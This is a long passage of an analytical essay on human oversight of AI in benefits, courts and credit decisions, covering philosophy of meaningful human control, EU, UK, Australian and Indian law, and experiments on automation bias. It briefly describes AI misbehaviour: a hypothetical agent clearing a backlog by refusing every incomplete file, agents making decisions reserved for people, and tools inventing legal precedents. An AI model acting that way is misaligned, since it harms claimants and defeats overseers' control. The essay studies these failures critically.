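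Philosophers have applied the idea of meaningful human control to other institutions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought it should cover transport, healthcare and the use of personal data, where mistakes can also damage people's lives. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts it to research, where it requires that scientists be able to understand how a model behaves by the standards of their own discipline.

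### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action in the way that matters for blame if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to. Someone who acts under brainwashing responds to reasons, but the reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the theory's two parts into conditions called tracking and tracing.

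Tracking means that the system verifiably responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The system must not only answer correctly but also be able to answer differently if those facts had been different. One image classifier was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

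The benefits agency could have the same problem. Suppose most claimants in its old files who had good cause for missing a medical examination had attached a typed letter from a doctor. A system trained on those files might learn to look for typed letters. It would agree with a careful reviewer on most of a random sample, but it would still refuse a woman who missed her examination because of a panic attack if her doctor's letter was handwritten.

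The agency could expose this by rerunning a file with one fact changed, the test suggested for Daniel's parole refusal. Replacing a typed letter with a handwritten one should make no difference. The agency could test in a similar way whether the system responds to human reasons. If parliament decided that caring for a sick child was a good cause, the system's decisions about parents doing so should change.

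The definition requires the system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose, so they can be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's. This is a problem when those people's reasons conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can perfectly track the reasons closest to its operation while failing to track more distant ones. For example, if a manager tells an AI agent to clear the backlog by March, the agent might do so by refusing every incomplete file. It would have followed the manager's instruction without serving parliament's purpose in creating the allowance.

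There is also a dispute about whether a system that acts on a person's bad reasons is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it offers a military advantage. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander wants, and that the commander is to blame for the attack. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports the opposing view, that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just those that move them.

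The first view is better for assigning blame. If a minister has the system built to reject panic attacks, it would be odd to call the system out of control when it does exactly what the minister intended. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track the *relevant* reasons, and they accept that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question. In a public agency, the law's reasons should normally take priority over the minister's, so the same system can be under the minister's control but not parliament's.

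### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

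The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and assigning someone a role does not give them either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range and accuracy, the presence of civilians, the risk that an enemy could take over the software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. A regulation can make the general responsible for these assessments even if the general is unable to make them. Operators also have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

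A decision can meet one condition without the other. A reviewer who decides claims by tossing a coin knows how the coin works and can expect to be blamed for using it, so the decision meets the tracing condition. It does not meet the tracking condition, because the result does not depend on what happened to the claimant.

### The four arrangements

When AI advises and a reviewer decides, both conditions can be met fairly easily. The reviewer has time to consider the cancelled bus and needs to know what the software tends to miss. However, *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that control fails if a system's design stops a person's correction from taking effect, and gives the example of a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system. A reviewer who believes the claimant about the bus also lacks control if the screen offers no way to record the cancellation as good cause.

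Both conditions can fail even when a reviewer signs every AI draft. Suppose the system looks for typed letters. The engineers know that it handles unusual claims badly, but they assume that reviewers catch the mistakes and don't feel responsible for the outcome. The reviewers know they must answer for the letters they sign, but they think the system is almost always right. Nobody understands both the system's weaknesses and their own responsibility for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure in an army whose programmers rely on its commanders, while the commanders overestimate the weapons.

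Human appeals help only the people who appeal. If the system wrongly refuses 400 people who had panic attacks and a tenth of them appeal successfully, the appeal officers' reasons change 40 decisions and the other 360 people remain refused. For the system to track those reasons, the agency would have to correct the system using the successful appeals and reopen the other cases. Somebody would also have to understand and answer for the whole system, because appeal officers see only the cases that people appeal.

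Both conditions can still be met when AI decides every claim and every appeal. Parliament could say what counts as a good cause, the agency could test whether decisions change with the relevant facts, and a director who understood the system's weaknesses could accept responsibility for them. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, would object that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control does not have to be close in time or space, although they doubt that official procedures alone can secure it.

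Meaningful human control is therefore stricter than the counterfactual test in ruling out the coin, but looser in allowing the people in control to have done all their judging years earlier.

### Who takes the blame

If nobody meets the tracing condition, the result may be a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The agency's engineers, reviewers and managers may each have been a little careless without any of them being responsible for the decision to refuse the woman, since none of them understood that the system worked by looking for typed letters.

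Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

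Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and a pilot raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. As the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other planes. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice for the emergency they were supposed to handle.

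Elish concludes that operators are most likely to take the blame just after a sudden, highly publicised accident. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that operators are always blamed. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard of the problem.

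This means her argument applies less directly to the agency than it first appears. Wrongful refusals come to light slowly, one at a time, so a responsibility gap may be more likely than public blame of a reviewer. Managers could still discipline the reviewer whose name is on the refusal letter. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. The blame may also fall on the claimant. Elish fears that people who believe they are at fault will not use their legal rights, and a claimant who thinks she filled in the form wrongly has little reason to appeal.

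### Decisions that a person must make

Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, take a harder line than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They argue that some governing functions must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, however capable AI becomes. In July 2026 Engin, Hand and others developed this idea in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. The non-delegable core, as they define it there, consists of decisions that involve at least one of the following:

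- fundamental rights
- coercive power
- irreversible consequences
- moral judgment in context that nobody can fully specify in advance

For these decisions, an accountable person must take part in deciding. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards is not enough, because answerability is different from accountability. An agency can make a system answerable by recording its outputs and inspecting its reasoning, but accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. Since an agency can also overrule or replace a machine, the argument depends mainly on the claim that a machine cannot bear responsibility.

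*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* lists welfare determinations among its examples. If every disability claim belongs to the core, the agency needs the 42 reviewers it started with. The paper leaves the core's exact boundary in each field to later work.

One objection is that people already make these decisions when they write the rules. If parliament defines good cause and the system applies the definition, parliament has made the decision. The paper replies that decisions in the core are those that no one can specify beforehand. When a system applies a principle to circumstances that the people who wrote it did not anticipate, those people have not made the decision.

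This reply works well for the panic attack, if parliament never considered panic attacks. It is much weaker for the rest of the core. Refusing a claimant whose income is over a fixed limit may affect a fundamental right, but parliament foresaw exactly that situation and settled it. The reply covers only decisions that call for moral judgment parliament did not foresee, so the other three categories need a separate defence.

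The paper's description of older government raises a further difficulty. Ministers used to answer to parliament for every decision made under their authority, though they could have been present at only a few. If accountability at a distance was good enough then, ministers might answer for a machine's decisions in the same way. Engin and colleagues could reply that a human clerk was at least present. But the clerk's contribution was judgment about the case, and they say their argument doesn't depend on human judgment being better.

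They also consider having a second AI check the first, but reject it because it lengthens the chain of authorisation without ending it in a person. That reasoning would rule out the agency's arrangement in which AI hears the appeals. They also address the objection that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They accept these as real gains, but only in answerability.

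Their own "accountability-capability paradox" shows how hard the core would be to protect. The better a system performs, the less officials can usefully second-guess it and the stronger the pressure to defer, so an official could be present at every decision without making any of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises the same problem about AI developers, and proposes that they disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they ensure that those people form their own judgment, and any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) would ask for a named person responsible for each decision, a previously used or tested power to stop the system, and figures on how many decisions changed after a challenge.

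A low reversal rate is hard to interpret. If reviewers handled 30,000 refusals and changed three, the system might be excellent, or the reviewers might be approving refusals without reading them. The agency could tell which only by running experiments to find out how many mistakes there were to catch.

### Responsibility without a right to rule

Meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, does not make an institution legitimate. Suppose the gang that controls a street buys an AI system to set each shopkeeper's payment. The system follows the boss's reasons exactly, and the boss understands it and knows who will be blamed. This meets both of their conditions, but the gang still has no right to the money. They say themselves that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. Requiring the system to track good reasons would not solve the problem,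 because even a gang that spent the money well would have no right to collect it.

Tracking still matters for an institution whose right to rule comes from another source. Parliament's authority covers a refusal only if the refusal follows from what parliament decided. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes administrative legitimacy as the state's lasting claim to govern through rules and reasons, and treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. A system that looks for typed letters might be accurate in most cases without applying parliament's rule in any of them.

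Tracing contributes less to legitimacy. It ensures that some person can fairly be held responsible, but that person might be an engineer at a foreign supplier whom claimants can't reach and ministers can't dismiss. The non-delegable core comes closer because it requires a person who is both authorised and accountable. But having that person present at every decision doesn't guarantee that a claimant can get a mistake corrected. An agency would have a better claim to legitimacy if AI made the decisions, a director answered to parliament for the pattern of decisions, and claimants could have a wrong refusal changed than if ten reviewers signed letters they had no time to check.

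## What the law requires of people when AI decides

Legislatures and courts have had to decide what people are owed when a machine judges them, although philosophers still disagree. Statutes and rulings are good evidence of what a society has promised people and what those people can enforce, but they cannot show that the promise is morally right or that the official a statute puts in charge reads the file.

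### When a score is already the decision

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

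Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, as the London barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If one person's signature were enough to exempt a decision from the article, any organisation could avoid it by employing somebody to sign.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the article's scope in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had denied credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score. The consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase the data, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing recounts in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the judges rejected this and held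 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the consumer could not have got an explanation from either company, since the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA would owe no explanation for a decision it hadn't made.

The ruling concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning is also relevant to the disability agency. If reviewers sign whatever the system drafts, the draft looks very much like the decision.

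It is less clear how to tell whether somebody draws strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers may be following the score, or its staff may be reading the applications and reaching the same conclusion. Cases where the score conflicts with the rest of the file help to distinguish the two. If the lender refuses even the low scorers who have secure jobs and no debts, its staff are probably just following the score.

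### A right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK, whose credit score was good according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), wanted to know why she had failed.

The court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", a phrase that datenschutz-notizen quotes in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Neither a general account of how credit scoring works nor a mathematical formula that the customer could not follow would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much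 the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she can see.

This explanation comes close to what Daniel, the prisoner refused parole, needed. It would tell him whether a hostel address would have changed the outcome, and investigators could check the answer by running his file again. But the right to an explanation is tied to automated decisions under Article 22, so if a person's involvement takes a decision outside that article, the applicant may lose the explanation too. CK could demand one from Dun & Bradstreet partly because the court had already ruled in SCHUFA that a score can be a decision.

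### A duty of oversight that does not yet apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The high-risk list includes systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits, so Article 14 would cover the disability agency.

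As of December 2026, the duty in Article 14 is not yet in force. It was due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late. An agency that installs its system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design has until 2 August 2030. A claimant refused benefits this year could therefore wait more than three years before Article 14 covers the system used to decide her claim.

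Even then, she could not insist that a person decide her claim. Article 14 requires that an overseer be *able* to override the system, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing each file. The agency's ten reviewers might formally satisfy it if the software had a clear override button and they had taken a course on automation bias.

### The British gap

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been free to make significant decisions by machine alone in most cases, if they meet the requirements of Article 22C of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). They must tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations,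 obtain human intervention and contest the result. In its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the legal charity Public Law Project had objected that the reform removed people's right not to have computers make these decisions without meaningful human involvement.

The old restriction still applies to sensitive data, including health data. A British disability agency could decide claims by machine alone only if the claimant explicitly consented, or if the decision served a substantial public interest and was either authorised by law or needed for a contract. Parliament could pass a law authorising such decisions.

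Article 22C applies only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by LOTI and Shoosmiths, advises that human review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent. The regulation gives little guidance on what counts as meaningful, but it requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision rested on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can settle other cases through regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament. They could declare that a reviewer's 9.6 minutes counts as meaningful involvement, in which case claimants would lose all four safeguards even if reviewers' work did not change.

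The safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the agency's system refuses a claimant by itself because she missed a medical examination, the agency must tell her about the decision and let her put her case to a person. Suppose a reviewer refuses another claimant for the same reason, after reading the system's recommendation and briefly thinking it over. If that thought was meaningful, the claimant gets none of these safeguards, even if the recommendation is what persuaded the reviewer. He may not even find out that AI was used. An agency that overestimates how meaningful its reviewers' involvement is will therefore also fail to give claimants information they are owed.

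The distinction makes some sense. If a person really has judged the claim, the claimant already has part of what the safeguards are meant to secure, and British benefit claimants can appeal to a tribunal anyway. The gap matters more where no such appeal exists, for example when an employer rejects a job applicant.

The safeguards are also weaker than they look. Article 22C requires only "human intervention", whereas the parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), refer to meaningful human involvement when somebody reconsiders a decision. The agency can offer the right to human intervention with ten reviewers because most people will not use it. If all 30,000 people it refuses in a year did, the reviewers would have 32 minutes for each, eight less than a careful reading takes.

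### A duty to ask about the machine

An older rule in British public law might fill the gap. It requires officials to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In 1976 the newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary doubted that the council could organise the selection in time, since teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace the schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

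In December 2026, Samiul Huq argued in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty covers decisions made with AI. (He is not the Huq who argued against a right to a human decision.) An official who relies heavily on a recommendation should inquire into whether the system is reliable and suitable for the task, as well as into the claimant. How much to ask would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. The duty doesn't depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved, so it would protect the second claimant too.

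Courts are cautious about enforcing an authority's duty to gather enough information before it decides. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority should mainly decide for itself what to investigate. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq replies that judges can keep the existing test, because what an authority needs to know to act rationally already depends on the circumstances. He also cites a 2019 ruling that having the relevant information matters more when discretion is wide, as it is for the reviewers deciding what counts as "good cause".

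His reply works well against an agency that asked nothing, but less well against one that only asked the supplier and received a report showing that the system agreed with reviewers in 96% of cases. Many judges would probably consider that inquiry rational, even though the report would not show that the system looks for typed letters. Craig's stricter review might uncover this. Neither version of the duty would help the rejected job applicant, because it binds public authorities. A claimant who doesn't know that the agency used AI also has no reason to challenge its inquiries.

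American courts have also relied on due process. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a 27-year-old West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose annual Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court found a due process violation because the contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given an "individualized rationale" for the cut. The decision depended on whether she had received reasons she could dispute, and a caseworker's signature would not have provided them.

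### Australia and the missing mind

Requiring a human mind behind a decision can also hurt the person it is supposed to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered some details into a template, and the computer generated a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt, including interest, with a lump sum. He paid it, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and no official had gone through one about the interest, so the office had made no decision that could bind it. The third judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as governments changed how they make decisions.

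Several Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as if an official had made it. This gives the claimant something to appeal against, but the official who is legally responsible may never have heard of the case. In 2023 the royal commission on the Robodebt scandal recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, and the debate since then has been partly about how to provide one.

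A framework that relies on appeals needs institutions with time to hear them. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many Australian courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If a chatbot helps 9,000 refused claimants appeal instead of 3,000, more people can use their rights, but the tribunal has a third as much time for each appeal unless it hires more staff or automates some of its work.

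### Judges and the duty to give reasons

Courts have stricter rules for themselves. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, after judges had complained that AI tools were inventing precedents. Some of these had influenced judgments, The Pioneer reports in *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). In late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft.

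The draft would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". No court could reach an outcome by algorithm alone, and judges would have to independently evaluate any AI output on sentencing. The draft would also forbid scoring people for the risk that they will flee or reoffend, even as advice to a judge, which would rule out tools like COMPAS. In the United States, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider a COMPAS score when sentencing as long as it does not determine the sentence.

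The Indian draft nevertheless creates a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption, and a court that refuses or restricts a tool must record its reasons. Officers may skip checking an AI output if they write down why. If the output is wrong, the officer alone is accountable for the decision and cannot blame an opaque system or an invented precedent. This stops judges from using software to avoid responsibility, but it could also make them take the blame for faults they had no means of finding, as Elish feared for pilots. Overworked magistrates would be under pressure to use the tool despite that risk.

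The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that AI may support a court's decision but must not replace the human reasoning that gives it legal force. According to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he holds that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. He argues that pattern-matching systems, however accurate overall, produce correlations rather than reasons of this kind.

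The point about correlations fits a risk score better than a language model, which can write twenty pages about the facts of one case. De Oliveira could answer that these pages may not explain how the model reached its result, but human judges' reasons don't always explain how they reached theirs either. Much of the argument then depends on the demand for a human author. Juries complicate that demand, because in many countries their verdicts send people to prison without giving reasons. Perhaps the public accepts juries because of who the jurors are, in which case giving reasons is only one source of a court's authority. The argument is stronger for judges sitting alone, because a losing party can challenge their reasons on appeal. It still leaves open whether a judge who reads an AI draft, agrees with it and signs it meets the demand, since that judge can defend the reasons but did not write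 them.

### Rules that people could recognise as their own

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* examines how law can lead people to regard AI-backed power as rightful. It distinguishes the forms of law, such as published and stable rules, from its substance, which includes a public role in writing the rules and a real chance to object. The forms have an effect on their own. In research the paper cites, legality raised perceived legitimacy among Chinese respondents even for online censorship and without independent courts, although fair treatment had a larger effect. This is also a warning that a government can win acceptance for bad rules by putting them in proper legal form.

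*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore proposes three principles:

- **Political integration.** Institutions that the public already recognises as having authority should make the important rules. For the disability agency, parliament or a regulator would settle what counts as good cause, and the supplier would not.
- **Familiarity.** People should be able to find the rules, understand them and predict roughly how they will be treated. The agency would publish a short rulebook in plain language, keep its categories stable and announce changes with reasons.
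- **Contestation and remedy.** People need an easy way to object, an impartial second look by a published deadline, and a remedy that corrects the rule as well as the individual result.

Existing law meets these principles unevenly. The Austrian ruling supports the principle of familiarity, but only after a decision has gone against somebody, when it is too late to help them predict it. Article 22C gives people a right to contest decisions but sets no deadline and does not require the person who intervenes to be independent of the original decision. Ministers could add both requirements by regulation.

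The third principle goes furthest beyond existing law, because none of these laws clearly requires an agency to reopen similar cases after one successful challenge. Under the paper's proposal, reviewers would have guaranteed access to the material they need, including material about the system. The agency would also keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. Anyone could then see if, for example, 40 people with panic attacks had won their appeals but the rule had stayed the same.

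## Experiments on whether human reviewers still judge

The law often gives reviewers the power to reject a machine's output, on the assumption that they can tell when to reject it. Researchers test this assumption by giving people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and recording how they respond.

### Green's review of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policies from around the world with research on how people use algorithms. Some of the policies restricted decisions made solely by machine, some let officials override the machine, and some required "meaningful" oversight. Most of the research suggested that people could not reliably do what any of these policies required.

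Automation bias persisted even when people had training and explicit instructions to check the system. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but usually for the worse, by detaining people whom the tool had recommended for release. Explanations didn't solve the problem, because they could make people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

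Some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often, which encourages reviewers to disagree. Green objects that an agency whose algorithm needs frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. Green similarly argues that there is no reason to give judges a score if it may only support decisions they would have reached anyway.

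Green concludes that oversight policies create a false sense of security, since they let agencies adopt faulty systems assuming that somebody will catch the faults. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval under his proposal. Much of the research he reviewed tested simple predictions such as risk scores. Language models can also write the reasons for a decision, so they needed new experiments.

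### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The closest match to the disability agency is an experiment by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and gave them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

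Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. That was a large improvement, but they would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and 65% with a perfect chatbot, so they rejected many correct answers. They also accepted wrong ones. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds, even though caseworkers without a chatbot answered these questions best.

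These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A reviewer at the agency could open the policy manual, but wouldn't have time to do so often in 9.6 minutes.

The effort needed to correct an AI's mistake also seems to matter. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. An agency that lets reviewers approve a draft with one click but requires a written justification for changing it is therefore likely to get more approvals.

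Training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better at judging how far to trust an algorithm's advice. But they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have differed from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. They also cite earlier research in which people misjudged how far to trust automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds for the agency, its reviewers will become less alert as its AI improves.

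Reviewers may also miss discrimination. In an experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI was programmed to be fair. Programming it to be fair did reduce gender bias, which human oversight had not done. Bias is hard to see in one file, so a reviewer might find each refusal of a claimant with panic attacks plausible and never learn that the system refuses nearly all such claimants.

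Judges seem less inclined to defer. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment tools in bail, sentencing and parole, and finds that the tools changed decisions modestly at most. The first randomised trial in a working court covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who never saw the recommendations. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this evidence.

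This partly conflicts with Green's account of automation bias, but it supports his doubts about whether people override machines well. It may also be weak evidence about the agency. Judges are independent and used to making up their own minds, and most of these tools give them only a simple score. A hurried reviewer with a finished letter on the screen has much more reason to accept it.

Some people override algorithms well. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, a subset made better bail decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial.

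### When review reduces errors

Review makes an agency more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disability agency's AI makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 claims. Reviewers correct 30% of these, or 600, and leave 1,400. They also wrongly overturn 3% of the 98,000 correct decisions, which adds 2,940 errors. The agency ends up with 4,340 errors, more than twice as many as the AI made by itself.

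| AI errors in 100,000 claims | Share of errors caught | Share of correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% | 3% | 4,340 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 3% | 2,940 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 0.5% | 1,890 |
| 2,000 | 70% | 0.5% | 1,090 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 3% | 16,400 |

Reviewers who overturn 3% of correct decisions make this AI's results worse even if they catch every error. At the original rates, review helps only if the AI gets more than about 9% of claims wrong. Many existing agencies have higher error rates than that. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. An AI trained on decisions like these might well need reviewers, at least until it improved.

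Counting every error equally can also be misleading. Suppose 1,500 of the AI's 2,000 errors are wrongful refusals, and reviewers look only at its 30,000 refusals. At the original rates, they would correct 450 wrongful refusals and grant the allowance to 855 people who don't qualify. Total errors would rise to 2,405, but wrongful refusals would fall to 1,050. Parliament might reasonably accept that trade if it thought leaving a disabled person without income was much worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify.

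Reviewers could also check fewer claims more carefully. Suppose the AI flags 10,000 doubtful claims, including 1,200 that it decided wrongly, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors by spending 40 minutes reading each claim in full. Even if they still overturn 3% of the correct decisions they review, the total number of wrong decisions falls to 1,544, and the work takes less than half of their 16,000 hours.

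This depends on the AI flagging the right claims. In *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), eight configurations of one language model sorted 1,200 questions from the British Parliament by topic. Their accuracy was similar, but the same rule for referring uncertain answers to a person would have referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of all answers, depending on the configuration. At the agency, that would be between 900 and 41,000 claims. For 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same answer but human coders had given a different one, so consulting a second AI would not reliably reveal mistakes either.

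Reviewers may also prefer selective review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes. Participants often tried to check every answer, which allowed about 15 seconds each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline answers. Only four small groups took part, and the study didn't measure whether these methods caught more errors.

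### A tool that shows its evidence

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the other side. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's own check is often their only protection. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less.

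Researchers built an assistant around a language model and randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student checked 12 cases against seven legal requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Averaged across the requirements, accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, so errors fell by almost half.

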